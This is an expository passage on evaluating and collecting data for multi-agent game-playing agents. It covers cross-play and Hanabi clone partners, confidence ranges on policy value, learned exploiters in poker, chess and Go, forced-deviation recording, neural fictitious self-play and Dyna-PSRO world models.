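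Another test, *cross-play*, pairs agents from separate training runs and needs no human data. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), it detects private conventions that agents develop in self-play. However, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that researchers have rarely checked whether rankings from cross-play with artificial partners predict results with people. The paper describes a planned study with 100 participants to check this.

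*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people with clones in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The clones kept the common conventions but lost rarer ones that distinguish people from AI agents. On a measure of indirect reference through colour hints, people scored about +61 percentage points and clones about −6. If a best response depends on a rare habit, testing it with a clone may therefore give the wrong result, even if the clone plays like a person most of the time.

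The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses artificial Hanabi partners that start as clones of human play and become stronger through self-play that keeps them close to it. When these partners were tested with plain clones, pairs either coordinated extremely well or failed completely. An average score can hide such failures, so a tester should look at the whole range of scores. Pairing with plain clones also can't show that the stronger partners kept a convention the clones had already lost.

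### Giving a range instead of one number

A learner that reports only its model's estimate hides how much of that estimate comes from data. It can instead calculate a low value $\underline V^{\hat\pi}$ for its policy, by subtracting confidence widths, and a high value $\overline V^*$ for the best possible policy, by adding them. If the widths are valid, then with high probability

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \overline V^* - \underline V^{\hat\pi}.$$

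In the sparse Left/Right record, Left then $a_1$ has a low value of 0.54. The record contains no plays of $x$, which could be worth as much as 1. The learner can therefore report that it earns at least 0.54 and that a best response would earn at most 0.46 more. The real difference is 0.3. With 1,000 episodes of random play, the learner chooses Right then $x$, and the possible loss is at most 0.99 − 0.81 = 0.18. (To hold for every estimate at once, the ranges would have to be slightly wider.)

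This range is more useful than a single number because it shows which missing data matter. Here the high value comes entirely from Right, so the learner needs more evidence about Right.

The range still assumes that the other agent plays as it did in the record, and it is only as reliable as the widths. Nguyen and Wellman's highest and lowest network predictions are a heuristic substitute, so if all four networks make the same mistake, the range will be narrow and wrong.

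### Why failing to find an exploit proves little

If the real game is available, someone can test the learner's policy by training an attacker to beat it. The test doesn't require the original opponent, since the attacker only needs the game and the learner's policy. For any attacking policy $\hat\nu$,

$$u_{-i}(\pi_i, \hat\nu) \le \max_\nu u_{-i}(\pi_i, \nu).$$

The attacker's return is therefore a lower bound on what a perfect attacker could earn, apart from luck in the test games. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was poor. Suppose the learner always plays Right then $x$, and the attacker has learned to play $v$ only 60% of the time. The learner still earns 0.4, although it would earn 0 if the attacker always played $v$.

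Timbers and colleagues compared learned attackers with exact calculations. Their attacker combines a neural network with a search that uses the target's policy to infer its hidden cards. They also tried *local best response*, a shallow search guided by a poker rule of thumb. The hold'em game in the table is a no-limit version with four betting options:

| Target | Game | Exact NashConv | Found by learned attacker | Found by local best response |
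|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | Hold'em | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | Hold'em | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |
| Plays at random | Leduc | 4.74 | 86% | not tested |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Leduc | 4.78 | 93% | not tested |

Neither attack was always better, so a tester should try several and report the largest gain. Ordinary matches are an even weaker test of how exploitable an agent is. A near-equilibrium strategy beat the trained Leduc agent but won only about 30% of what a best response could have won.

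A learned attacker can fail even when its target is beatable. In chess, the attacker could exploit an early version of a program but none of the later versions, although even the fully trained program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had no signal to learn from. They suggest starting it from a network already trained to predict the results of self-play games, instead of from random weights.

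In Go, the attacker won consistently by exploiting how the computer scored the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the win to the target. The lower bound was valid for the game as programmed, but it gives little evidence of how well the target plays under human scoring.

If the learner computes the attack only inside its own model, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. In the Left/Right game, for example, a best response earns the learner 0.9, but it would estimate 0.6 from a sparse record with no visit to Right and 1 from a sparse record with the lucky $y$. Valid confidence widths can restore a bound.

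Smith and Wellman used learned models to estimate the payoffs between policies in their apple-picking game. The estimated payoff tables were generally more than 100 away from the real ones in Euclidean distance, and several were more than 1,000 away. Smith and Wellman concluded that these estimates couldn't replace payoffs measured in the real game.

### Recording games in which one agent deviates

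If the learner can record more play, it should collect data on decisions that its usual policy avoids. In the sparse Left/Right game, the current policy goes Right once in 1,000 episodes and then always plays $y$. Suppose the learner instead goes Right in 10% of episodes regardless of its policy and chooses $x$ or $y$ at random, while the other agent plays as usual:

| Recording rule | Episodes needed for 250 visits to Right | Plays of $x$ |
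|---|---|---|
| Current play | about 250,000 | 0 |
| 10% forced deviation | about 2,500 | about 125 |

The forced rule needs a hundredth as many episodes and supplies the missing data on $x$. After 125 plays, the estimate for $x$ has a margin of about 0.12, which is enough to show that $x$ beats $a_1$.

Exploring also loses few points here. A forced visit to Right earns 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than Left then $a_1$, so 250 visits lose 25 points. The best response earns 0.3 more per game, which makes up for this loss after 84 games.

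In this example, the designer knew that Right needed testing. If a deviating learner chose randomly at both steps, it would go Right only half the time and need about 5,000 episodes. In a longer game with three options at each of five decisions, a random player follows any particular sequence once in 243 games. If the learner deviated in only 10% of games, it would follow that sequence about once in 2,430 games.

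Only one agent should deviate at a time. In the earlier five-step example with three actions per agent, unilateral coverage required 485 of the 59,049 possible courses of play. If both agents played at random, only 0.8% of games would follow one of those 485. If one agent played its deterministic equilibrium policy while the other deviated, every game would follow one of them. In practice, the agents don't know the equilibrium and can only deviate from their current policies, so they have to repeat these deviations as those policies change.

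Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use the same principle in an algorithm called BLADES. It plays games in which one agent deviates while the others follow the current policy, then queries an expert for the actions to take in the states these games reach. In recorded play against an actual opponent, the opponent's own moves serve as the expert's answers. BLADES tries every deviation in a chosen set, which is feasible only if the set is small, so a large game requires sampling deviations.

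The log should record which agent deviated and the probability with which it chose each action. Without this information, later users can't correctly reweight the games or separate the agent's usual behaviour from its forced choices. Users should also check whether the other agent changed its play in response to the deviations, because if it did, the new data would describe a different opponent.

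### Using exploratory opponents

A separate exploratory program can also lead an agent into decisions it rarely faces, as Probe did in hold'em. In Kuhn poker, if the program bets half the time, its opponent faces a bet in half the hands the program opens.

A random player may not survive long enough to reach situations that require skill. If keeping a rally alive requires choosing the right one of three shots ten times in a row, a random player succeeds on average once in 59,049 attempts. A useful dataset therefore needs skilled play with some deviations, as well as games with exploratory partners.

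### Mixing best responses with average play

*Neural fictitious self-play*, the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, is another way to choose what play to record. Each agent has one network for its approximate best response and another for the average of its past best responses. Before each game, the agent chooses the best response with probability $\eta = 0.1$ and the average policy otherwise.

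The two agents choose independently, so both use their average policies in 81% of games, and most of the data therefore comes from stable behaviour. In another 18%, exactly one agent uses its best response, which tests it against the other's average policy. Both use their best responses in the remaining 1%. If the agents always played their average policies, they would collect no examples of their best responses to include in the average.

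In Leduc poker, the method approached an equilibrium with $\eta = 0.1$ but stopped improving farther from equilibrium with $\eta = 0.5$. Agents that played only their current best responses, apart from occasional random actions, stayed far from equilibrium. Their games were too similar and covered too few situations. These results come from one small game, so 0.1 is a reasonable starting point but not a general rule.

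Playing the computed best response is a good way to correct overestimated actions. If a lucky result leads the learner to choose Right then $y$, using that policy in 10% of 1,000 new games would add about 100 plays of $y$, which would quickly reveal the mistake.

It is a poor way to find missed opportunities. Once the learner has returned to Left, it reaches $x$ only through two random actions. With a 6% chance of acting at random at each step, the starting rate in the Leduc experiments, it would play $x$ about once in 11,000 games. Forced deviations find missed opportunities much faster, so a recording plan should include both.

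### Recording many pairs of strategies

Smith and Wellman's seven models of the apple-picking game are *world models*, networks that predict players' observations and rewards. The mix of random and skilled play in the data affected how well the models predicted these.

Smith and Wellman also tested whether the models helped a learner find a best response to a policy that had not supplied any of the data. A learner trained only on real games picked 23.0 apples on average. A learner that first practised in a world model picked 31.2, but one that practised in a weaker model from the same set picked 26.1.

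The choice of model mattered more when the learner also used it to look one move ahead during real games. This learner picked 44.1 apples after practising in the better model and 21.0 after practising in the weaker one, although the second figure varied widely between runs. A learner that looked ahead without first practising in the model picked only 10.0, even with the better model. A world model can therefore make a learner worse, depending on the model's training data and how the learner uses it.

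Smith and Wellman built these ideas into *Dyna-PSRO*, which trains a world model while PSRO runs. PSRO already plays its saved policies against each other to measure their payoffs, so these games provide varied training data without any extra play. Ten policies in a symmetric two-player game form 55 pairs, including each policy paired with itself. Dyna-PSRO also adds the games it plays while training new best responses.

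In the apple-picking game, Dyna-PSRO reached zero measured regret after 3.2 million recorded sequences of 20 steps. Ordinary PSRO's lowest regret within 20 million sequences was 5.45. In a version where players saw images, Dyna-PSRO reached a regret of 0.89 after about 5 million sequences and PSRO finished at 2.50, but their margins of error overlapped.

These regret figures cover only deviations to policies that one of the two methods found. Zero regret therefore means none of those policies did better, but a stronger attacker might. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of varied data from the benefit of practising and planning in the model.
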